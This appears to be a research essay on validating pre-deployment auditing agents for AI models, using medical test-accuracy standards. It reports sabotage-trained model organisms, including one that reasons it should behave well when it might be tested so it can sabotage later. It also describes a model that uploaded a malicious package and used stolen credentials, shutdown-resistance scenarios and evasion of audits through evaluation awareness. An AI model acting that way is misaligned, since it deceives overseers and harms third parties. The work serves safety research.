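> Claude Haiku 4.5 had a text-completion tool and was told that a hidden behaviour was present. Its list of up to ten guesses included that behaviour in 58.0% of 896 audits, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The audits covered 14 behaviours across 56 versions of one base model, with 16 runs per version. The success rate was about 85% on models trained on documents and 31% on models trained by demonstration. The rate for demonstrations with KTO is not stated in the text. Results are charted by model, but the range across behaviours is not stated. Agreement between runs is also not stated, but it is at least about 65%. False alarms on clean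 models were not measured.

Sheshadri and colleagues could fill in the first three blanks from their existing results. They might also be able to estimate how often the agent's first choice was right, because its instructions require it to state its confidence in the file for each suspected behaviour. They would need new audits only for the false-alarm rate.

The long version is clumsy. A shorter one, such as "58% with ten guesses, 31% on the harder half of the models, false alarms not measured", would still give a developer far more information than the percentage alone.

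### Other proposals for reporting AI evaluations

Several groups have proposed formats for AI evaluation reports. Most of these formats document how well a model performs a set of tasks, and none centers on comparing affected cases with clean ones.

*Audit Cards* (2025) comes closest in subject. Based on 25 papers and interviews with experts, it sets out six features an audit report should cover: who carried out the audit, what they examined, how they did it, what access they had, how they protected the audit's integrity, and who reviewed it. This helps readers judge how independent an audit was. But none of the six is devoted to the auditor's error rates, so a completed card could describe a careful audit by an agent that misses most problems.

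Evaluation Cards are the most ambitious of these formats. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) derived the framework from 52 papers and built software that fills in much of it from existing records. They applied the software to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the model, benchmark and metric combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

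The cards also place each score in a hierarchy, from a family of benchmarks down to a single subset and scoring rule. This would suit AuditBench well, because a reader could move from the 58.0% to the rate for one training method. But the cards assign each score to the model under test, so an auditing study would also need to link the auditor's score to the condition of each target model, including the clean ones. Reuel and colleagues also let evaluators skip fields, so a study without clean models could leave the field for them empty.

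*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies that test a named language model on a practical task. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 papers and estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, although the studies tested particular models. Among the papers whose full text they could analyse, 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Only 1.18% of those they could assess disclosed all the relevant settings, such as tools and reasoning mode.

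Auditing studies need the same discipline, since the 58.0% is a result for Haiku 4.5, not for AI auditors in general. Gringras and Salahshoor intend VERSIO-AI as an add-on to guidelines such as STARD-AI, and for auditing agents it would mainly expand the item on details of the test. It is mainly meant to keep readers from underestimating AI because researchers tested an old or poorly equipped model. An auditing study can also overstate an agent's ability by using easy target models or a lenient rule for success, and readers can't tell this from the agent's settings.

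Government bodies have concentrated on benchmarks too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted AI 800-2, a guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, comments were open until 31 March 2026. No final version appears to have followed. The draft focuses on measuring capabilities, though NIST says many of its practices apply to other properties of models. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective. An auditing agent needs to be both accurate and reliable, since a developer may be able to run it only once or twice.

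In a separate NIST report, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend analysing test results with statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each item and divide the variation in results among its sources. In an audit, such a model could separate variation between behaviours from variation between target models and between repeated runs.

An international network of AI institutes published its own best practices in July 2026 (NAAIMES, 2026). The document explicitly excludes adversarial testing and the evaluation of AI agents, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. An auditing agent is an agent that does adversarial testing, so both exclusions apply to a study of one. For agents, NAAIMES (2026) refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft.

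Jiang and Colditz show that a medical checklist can work for AI agents. They followed STROBE, the reporting guideline for observational studies. They treated each agent as a member of a cohort, calculated the sample size beforehand and fixed the scoring rules in a protocol. In a second group of 106 agents, a reviewer who did not know the automatic scores checked a random sample of 50 tasks. Auditing studies could adopt all of these practices. However, STROBE covers associations between a behaviour and a later event, so it has no items for an index test, a reference standard or the four-cell table that compares them.

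### Do reporting guidelines change practice?

The journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists compulsory in February 2016. In *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared 39 accuracy studies the journal published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. Two reviewers scored each paper on 29 STARD items. The median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5, so the typical 2019 paper still left out about a third of the items.

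The total conceals much larger changes in individual items.

| STARD item | Reported in 2015 | Reported in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram | 38% | 96% |
| How researchers sampled the patients | 56% | 93% |
| Patients' baseline characteristics | 62% | 93% |
| Blinding of those who applied the reference standard | 26% | 37% |
| Handling of missing data | 31% | 22% |
| Handling of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% |
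| Reason for the sample size | 5% | 11% |
| Cross-tabulation | 5% | 11% |

The jump from 38% to 96% may be partly because editors can easily see whether a paper has a flow diagram. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a missing cross-tabulation is just as easy to see, and only three of the 27 later papers included one. In auditing studies, the most important items should be checked one by one, because a study could report two thirds of a long list and still omit the false-alarm rate.

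A comparison of two periods also cannot prove that the checklist caused the change. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that after STARD appeared in 2003, adherence rose from 65.3% to 74.1% in MRI studies and from 61.6% to 79.0% in CT studies. It stayed at about 72% in studies of SPECT, a scan that uses a radioactive tracer. Reporting quality was more closely linked to a journal's impact factor than to whether its instructions mentioned STARD. After adjustment for impact factor, however, adherence was level before 2003 and then rose by about 1.5 percentage points a year. This is consistent with the guideline having a gradual effect, although other changes in medical publishing could have contributed.

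Some omissions are common across specialties. *The quality of reporting of primary test accuracy studies* covers 300 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology, most of them from before STARD. In both fields, fewer than half of the papers adequately reported whether the people interpreting the reference standard were blind to the test result, how reproducible the test was, or the tabulated results. The equivalents for auditing agents are the grader's blinding, run-to-run agreement and the four-cell table. The last two are part of the minimum set, and authors seem unlikely to add them unless specifically asked.

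Requiring authors to follow STARD may improve reporting more than encouraging them to. Papers in *Radiology* reported more items on average than those in *European Radiology*, which began encouraging authors to follow STARD in 2017 but did not require it. The two journals differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The same research group had earlier examined *European Radiology* in Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*.

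### The cost of complete reporting

Forty items are a lot for a small research team. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) assessed 27 guidelines for medical AI in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*. They gave STARD-AI high marks in most areas but listed its length as a possible barrier to use. Reuel and colleagues argue against any form that evaluators must complete by hand, on the grounds that such forms duplicate work teams have already done for other documents and that few people have adopted them.

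Software can reduce much of this work. An audit program already records the model version, the token budget, the instructions and the result of every run, so it could also produce the four-cell table and the agreement between runs. Adding clean models takes more work. AuditBench made 896 runs with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 in total. Auditing 30 clean models 16 times each with the best tool would add 480 runs, and remeasuring the detection rate under the new instructions would add another 896. Together, these 1,376 runs are about 12% of the original number. With four runs per model instead of 16, the total would be 344 runs, or 3%. Training the clean models would be additional work, but later studies could reuse them.

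A team that cannot afford this can still write "false alarms not measured", which costs nothing.

### Keeping published tests useful

Publishing a complete report can make a test less valid for later agents. If researchers release their target models, planted behaviours and transcripts, developers may train later auditor models on them, deliberately or by accident. An agent could then score well by recalling answers from its training data.

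STARD-AI's items cover whether the outputs exist, whether others can examine them, and what restrictions apply. They do not require researchers to make everything public. A team could publish all its counts and keep some of the models private, with an outside evaluator checking the transcripts. NIST has begun to run tests in this way for other kinds of AI. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme in which NIST tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis.

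Private cases can also reveal leaks. Suppose researchers publish half of their behaviours and withhold the other half, and an older auditor finds 50% of each. If a newer one finds 90% of the public half and 55% of the private half, it has probably learned some of the answers, and the 55% is the better estimate of its ability. Each half needs enough behaviours to rule out chance as the explanation, and outsiders must trust whoever holds the private half. Readers also cannot tell whether a failure on "private behaviour 6" matters to them, so the report should at least give the behaviour's general type and severity.

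### Complete reports of weak studies

Completing a checklist does not make up for a small sample, such as three sabotaging models, and a high score does not show that the design was sound. In the *Radiology* study, cohort and case-control studies both reported a median of 18.5 items, although case-control designs tend to exaggerate accuracy. A reader who judged quality by the number of items reported would have rated the two designs equally.

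Medicine judges the risk of bias separately from the completeness of reporting, with tools such as QUADAS-3. A complete report supplies the facts for that judgement. The overt-saboteur study, for example, would have looked much stronger if Treutlein and colleagues had reported only "100% accuracy" instead of the results for all five models. Authors may still advertise a completed checklist as a seal of approval. Publishing the items without a total score would make that harder.

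### Who could enforce the list

Medical journals can refuse a paper that lacks a checklist, but much of the research on auditing agents appears in preprints, company blogs and system cards, where no editor can require one. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals and peer reviewers to enforce VERSIO-AI. They also want funders to make disclosure a condition of grants and to pay for access to current models. Those measures could reach academic auditing studies, but companies can publish their own audits without a journal or a grant.

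Self-reporting by companies has a poor record so far. Reuel and colleagues compared how model developers and outside parties reported the same results. The outside parties filled in 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields, and the developers filled in none.

The people who use the results can put some pressure on developers to report the six minimum items. Benchmark maintainers could refuse to list an agent's score without them. A company could require them before it cites a tool's detection rate in a system card, and outside evaluators could require them before they adopt the tool. Developers could still choose to publish a single percentage. But with a short, familiar list, any reader would know to ask for a missing false-alarm rate, and developers would find it harder to explain the omission as an oversight.

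## Judging whether a published figure applies to a deployed model

A company about to release a model may have a complete validation report and still not know whether the reported detection rate holds for that model. The rate may be wrong even for the models in the study, for example because the researchers tuned the auditing agent on them. It may also be accurate for those models but not apply to the new one.

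In *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*, Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues (2023) distinguish bias, which comes from flaws in a study, from concerns about applicability. Their example is a rapid antigen test studied in children. Even if the study has no serious flaws, its results may not apply to the adults a doctor wants to test. A confidence interval addresses neither problem, because it covers only random error.

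AuditBench's 58.0% is probably slightly too high because it is the best of 13 results. Rerunning the winning tool on new models of the same kind would correct that, but no number of runs on versions of Llama 3.3 would show how the agent performs on a Claude model.

### QUADAS-3 and the ideal trial

Medical reviewers judge both problems with QUADAS-3, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, introduced in February 2026 to replace a version from 2011. It has six phases:

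1. State the question that the review should answer.
2. Describe the ideal test accuracy trial for that question.
3. Draw a diagram of how patients moved through each study.
4. Choose the accuracy estimates to assess.
5. Judge each estimate's risk of bias and applicability.
6. Give an overall judgement.

The ideal trial is the study that researchers would run if they faced no constraints. Reviewers describe it before they assess any real study, so that they compare every study with the same standard.

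QUADAS-3 gives one verdict per estimate, whereas the older version gave one per study. In *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026) explain that a single study may report results for several diseases, model versions, thresholds or test sets. Some of these results can be sound and others not.

Reviewers judge the risk of bias in four domains (participants, index test, target condition and analysis) and applicability in the first three. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection*, all 28 estimates had a high risk of bias. Twenty-five had problems in the analysis, mainly because researchers treated teeth or images from the same patient as independent and mishandled missing or unclear results. An auditing study makes the first of these mistakes if it counts 896 runs on 56 models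 as 896 independent observations.

### Can Anthropic's audit detect an overt saboteur?

The overt-saboteur study is a good test case because Anthropic has a practical use for its result. Treutlein and colleagues infer from the study that the company's pre-release audit "would detect if current Claude models were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic". They base this claim on the sensitivity of a human working with the agent, which was three out of three.

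| Domain | Ideal trial | Actual study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Many new Claude models, some of which became saboteurs without anyone intending it | Three models trained to sabotage and two benign ones |
| Index test | The full pre-release audit, by the usual staff | A lightweight version, by one of the usual staff |
| Target condition | Overt sabotage during real work at Anthropic | Overt sabotage on held-out internal tasks |
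| Analysis | Every model counted, with enough saboteurs for a narrow interval | Every model counted, with three saboteurs |

Nobody can run the ideal trial, because there is no known supply of models that became saboteurs by accident. Comparing the real study with the ideal trial still shows where the study falls short and in which direction each difference probably moves the result.

**Participants.** The study uses a case-control design, comparing models deliberately made to sabotage with separately chosen benign models. Medical reviewers often rate such designs as having a higher risk of bias. In *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, six of 12 studies had a high risk of bias under QUADAS-3, mostly because they used this design.

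The saboteurs were easier to catch than the claim assumes. They were supposed to sabotage only Anthropic, but they also sabotaged some unrelated coding work, so the agent did not always need to imitate the company convincingly. The agent also obtained incriminating statements by starting the models' answers for them and by reading their scratchpads. Treutlein and colleagues warn that these techniques may work only on models made in these particular ways, though they also found explicit acts of sabotage by all three models.

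The benign models' erratic behaviour had the opposite effect, because it hid the saboteurs' high scores. But a real saboteur might still be hard to spot among better-behaved models, because the study's saboteurs came from the same erratic model as the benign ones, which probably raised their scores too. A saboteur that otherwise behaved as well as a released model would have lower average scores, and nobody in the study audited one.

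**Index test.** This domain gives the claim its best support. The agent ran with the settings of a real pre-release audit. Bowman judged its results without knowing which models were saboteurs, and he does the same job in real audits. The short time limit should have made his task harder. In a real audit, staff would also have followed up the warning signs he noticed in the benign models.

The claim is weaker because someone playing an auditing game expects to find saboteurs, while someone auditing an ordinary release has never encountered one and may dismiss the behavior in the same transcript as a mistake. The result also depends on one person's skill at choosing which transcripts to read.

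**Target condition.** The risk of bias is low because the makers knew which models they had trained to sabotage. Applicability is good as long as readers apply the figure only to overt sabotage. Two of the saboteurs learned from examples written under an instruction to avoid detection, but both still committed blatant sabotage at times. A model that only worked slightly below its ability would leave no transcript of blatant sabotage. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with its capability, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do effectively.

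The analysis has little risk of bias because the results include all five models. The sensitivity estimate is very imprecise because three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true sensitivity of 29%.

The study's title, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, is therefore well supported. Three models are too few to justify the claim that the audit "would" detect such a saboteur, even when the claim is qualified with "suggests".

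In the same study, the agent working alone found one saboteur out of three. The erratic benign models matter most for this result, because the agent relied on average scores. The one-in-three figure may therefore be too low for an audit of a production model, although the three-out-of-three figure may be too high.

### Evaluation awareness

Both estimates assume that a model behaves the same way in an audit as in deployment. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make this assumption false. A hostile model could behave well whenever it suspects an audit, or sabotage only when it is certain that the situation is real.

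One transcript from the saboteur study shows the reasoning this would take. An employee without the necessary authority ordered Model 4 to release another AI system outside the company. Model 4 wrote that the order might be a test, in which case refusing would build trust and give it more freedom to sabotage later. It then refused, which was the correct action, so only its written reasoning revealed its intent to sabotage.

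An audit could miss sabotage if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a hostile model would commit sabotage in 1% of 2,100 audit conversations if it believed they were all real, but commits none in those it recognises as tests.

| Share of conversations the model recognises | Expected acts of sabotage | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 2.1 | 88% |
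| 98% | 0.42 | 34% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

A long audit can still work if the model notices fairly often that it is being tested, but not if it notices almost every time. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to behave well when they noticed a test, so the three successes are no evidence about a model that does behave well when it notices one.

### Measuring realism

The easiest way to measure awareness is to count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of 17% to 21% of audits for some models. These rates are a lower bound on awareness, because a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

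Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, use a different measure, the *realism win rate*. A judge model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so a judge that could not tell them apart would give a rate of about 50%. Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this measure as closer to an upper bound on awareness, because the judge knows that one transcript is a test and can compare the two.

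Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real instructions, tools and code to use instead of invented ones. In their five scenarios, Petri asked a coding assistant to fix a bug without changing the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. Over 50 audits, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge, the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

The target did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5, but the judge still identified the audit in two thirds of pairs. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being audited.

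Real materials helped much less in a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown after learning that a newer model was about to replace it. The win rate was near zero even with the library. A more detailed and plausible seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library raised it to 19.3%. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains the difference by separating cues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool results, from cues in the task itself. Auditors can fix the environmental cues, but an opportunity to resist shutdown looks like a test however well they stage it, and removing that opportunity would defeat the purpose of the audit.

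The win rate also depends on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts. Menon compared ten audit transcripts with ten real conversations, showing the judge each pair in both orders. Judges were more likely to call an audit realistic when it came second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with the stronger Opus 4.5.

Menon then balanced the order and compared the win rates with scores that the same judges gave to single transcripts. No audit scored higher on average than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In paired comparisons, however, Opus 4.5 picked the audit 4.4% to 7% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 picked it 28% to 45% of the time. In a small trial on audits made with the library of real materials, Opus 4.5 never ranked an audit above a real conversation, even when the audit came second.

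The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% probably reflects a real improvement, since two other measures of realism also improved. But the 32.8% figure depends heavily on the judge, and a stronger model might recognise nearly all of the same audits. Researchers should show each pair in both orders and include a judge at least as capable as the model they plan to audit.

Other attempts to improve realism suggest that the course of a conversation matters more than its wording. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a generator that writes user messages in the style of real ones. The researchers gave it to Petri for 50 audits of sycophancy. The win rate for opening messages rose from 23% to 47%, but whole audits showed no improvement. The judge flagged unnatural users less, but it still flagged the harmful subject matter and conversations that built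 up too neatly.

Ahlqvist and colleagues had more success by revising every step of the audit. The auditor drafts four versions of its next action, a copy of the target model criticises each one, and the auditor rewrites them. After two rounds, the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. They tried this on 149 seed instructions, with each target model as its own judge.

| Target model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate after revision |
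|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is poor evidence that it can't recognize a test. GPT-5.5, for example, very rarely mentioned being in a test but picked out the standard audit in 99% of pairs.

For coding audits, Ahlqvist and colleagues also placed the target inside a real coding program such as Claude Code, with its actual instructions and tool definitions. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, and combining it with revision worked better than either method alone. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) goes further by starting from a real, harmless coding session, which the auditor then continues for several turns.

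Making an audit more realistic can weaken its focus on what it was meant to test. After revision, the audits followed their seed instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, whose criticism often ignored the audit's purpose. Longer, branching audits that used about the same amount of compute produced more worrying behaviour but less realistic transcripts. A validation study should therefore measure the detection rate again after any such change. It could also audit the same model organisms at two levels of realism, and include some that were trained to behave well whenever they recognise a test.

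### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

Researchers seldom see how an audit performs on a fault that nobody planted. Anthropic had such a case in 2026, after four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises. A configuration error had left those systems accessible to the models.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. When it found that it had access, it uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that the environment was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not.

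Anthropic had reported milder recklessness in earlier system cards, but acknowledges that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The incidents show that an audit can miss a serious fault because none of its scenarios brings it out. A validation study will rarely reveal such a gap if the same researchers, with the same idea of what might go wrong, choose both the planted behaviours and the scenarios. The incidents do not refute the claim about overt sabotage, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

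Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The people who designed this test already knew about the fault, so the figures measure how well the audit confirms the fault, not whether it would have discovered it.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model appeared to believe, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake. Anthropic cannot tell how much of this behaviour would occur if the model believed the setting was real.

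Past incidents could still serve as validation cases if a company kept the affected models and gave them to auditors who had not heard of the incidents. There would be few such cases, and an auditing agent trained after reports of the incidents came out might recognise them.

Another option is to plant a cause of the behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage it to exploit flaws in its tasks, a fault that ordinary training can also produce. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models ever did. Such an organism is probably closer to a natural case than one trained to imitate thousands of examples of the behaviour, though its makers have less control over what it learns.

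### When a validation expires

Even a sound, relevant result covers only one version of the audit and one generation of models. The saboteur study dates from January 2026, and all five of its models derive from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The phrase "current Claude models" has since come to refer to different models.

| What has changed | Why the old figure may no longer hold | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|
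| Auditor model | It may investigate differently or miss different things | Audit the stored model organisms again |
| Target generation | Newer models may recognise audits more often or hide problems better | Make new organisms from the new generation |
| Tools or scenarios | A change may help with some behaviours and harm others | Repeat the audits and compare results by behaviour |
| Human reviewer | Another person may read other transcripts | Have several people judge the same stored results |

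The measured realism of an audit depends on the target model. With the same auditor and seed instructions, Sonnet 4.6 mistook the audit for real use in 10% of pairs, while the more capable Opus 4.8 did so in 2%.

Improvements to the tools can also lower sensitivity. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter for unrealistic steps, which together reduced mentions of testing by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. But the opportunities for misbehaviour came later and stood out less, so some models missed them, and those audits could not show what the models would have done if they had noticed.

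Some changes happen without an announcement. Kachmar and colleagues note that providers may alter hosted models in ways that researchers cannot inspect, and they advise recording the exact model identifier and the date of access. An auditing team could also rerun a few stored audits regularly. A sudden change in the results would show that the test is no longer the one the team validated.

### How system cards word the result

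Anthropic's 2026 system cards mostly present audit results as comparisons between models. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In the July card, Anthropic calls Claude Opus 5 "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit".

This kind of ranking can be made without knowing the audit's sensitivity, as long as the audit exposes problems equally well in both models. If the newer model recognises more of the conversations as tests and behaves better in them, its score will improve even if its behaviour in deployment stays the same.

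Claims about absolute risk depend more directly on validation. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 treats the alignment assessment as one claim and the model's inability to undermine that assessment as another, and it places evaluation awareness and realism under the second. The separation is useful because evidence that an audit catches models that don't try to hide supports only the first claim.

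In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the security incidents. A card that relies on a validation study could state the limits of that study just as plainly. For a hypothetical new model, the note might read:

> In January 2026, an experienced auditor using a lightweight version of this audit caught three of three overt saboteurs and cleared two of two benign models. All five models came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. We have since changed the auditor model and the scenarios without repeating the study. We have never tested the audit on saboteurs that behave well when they recognise a test.
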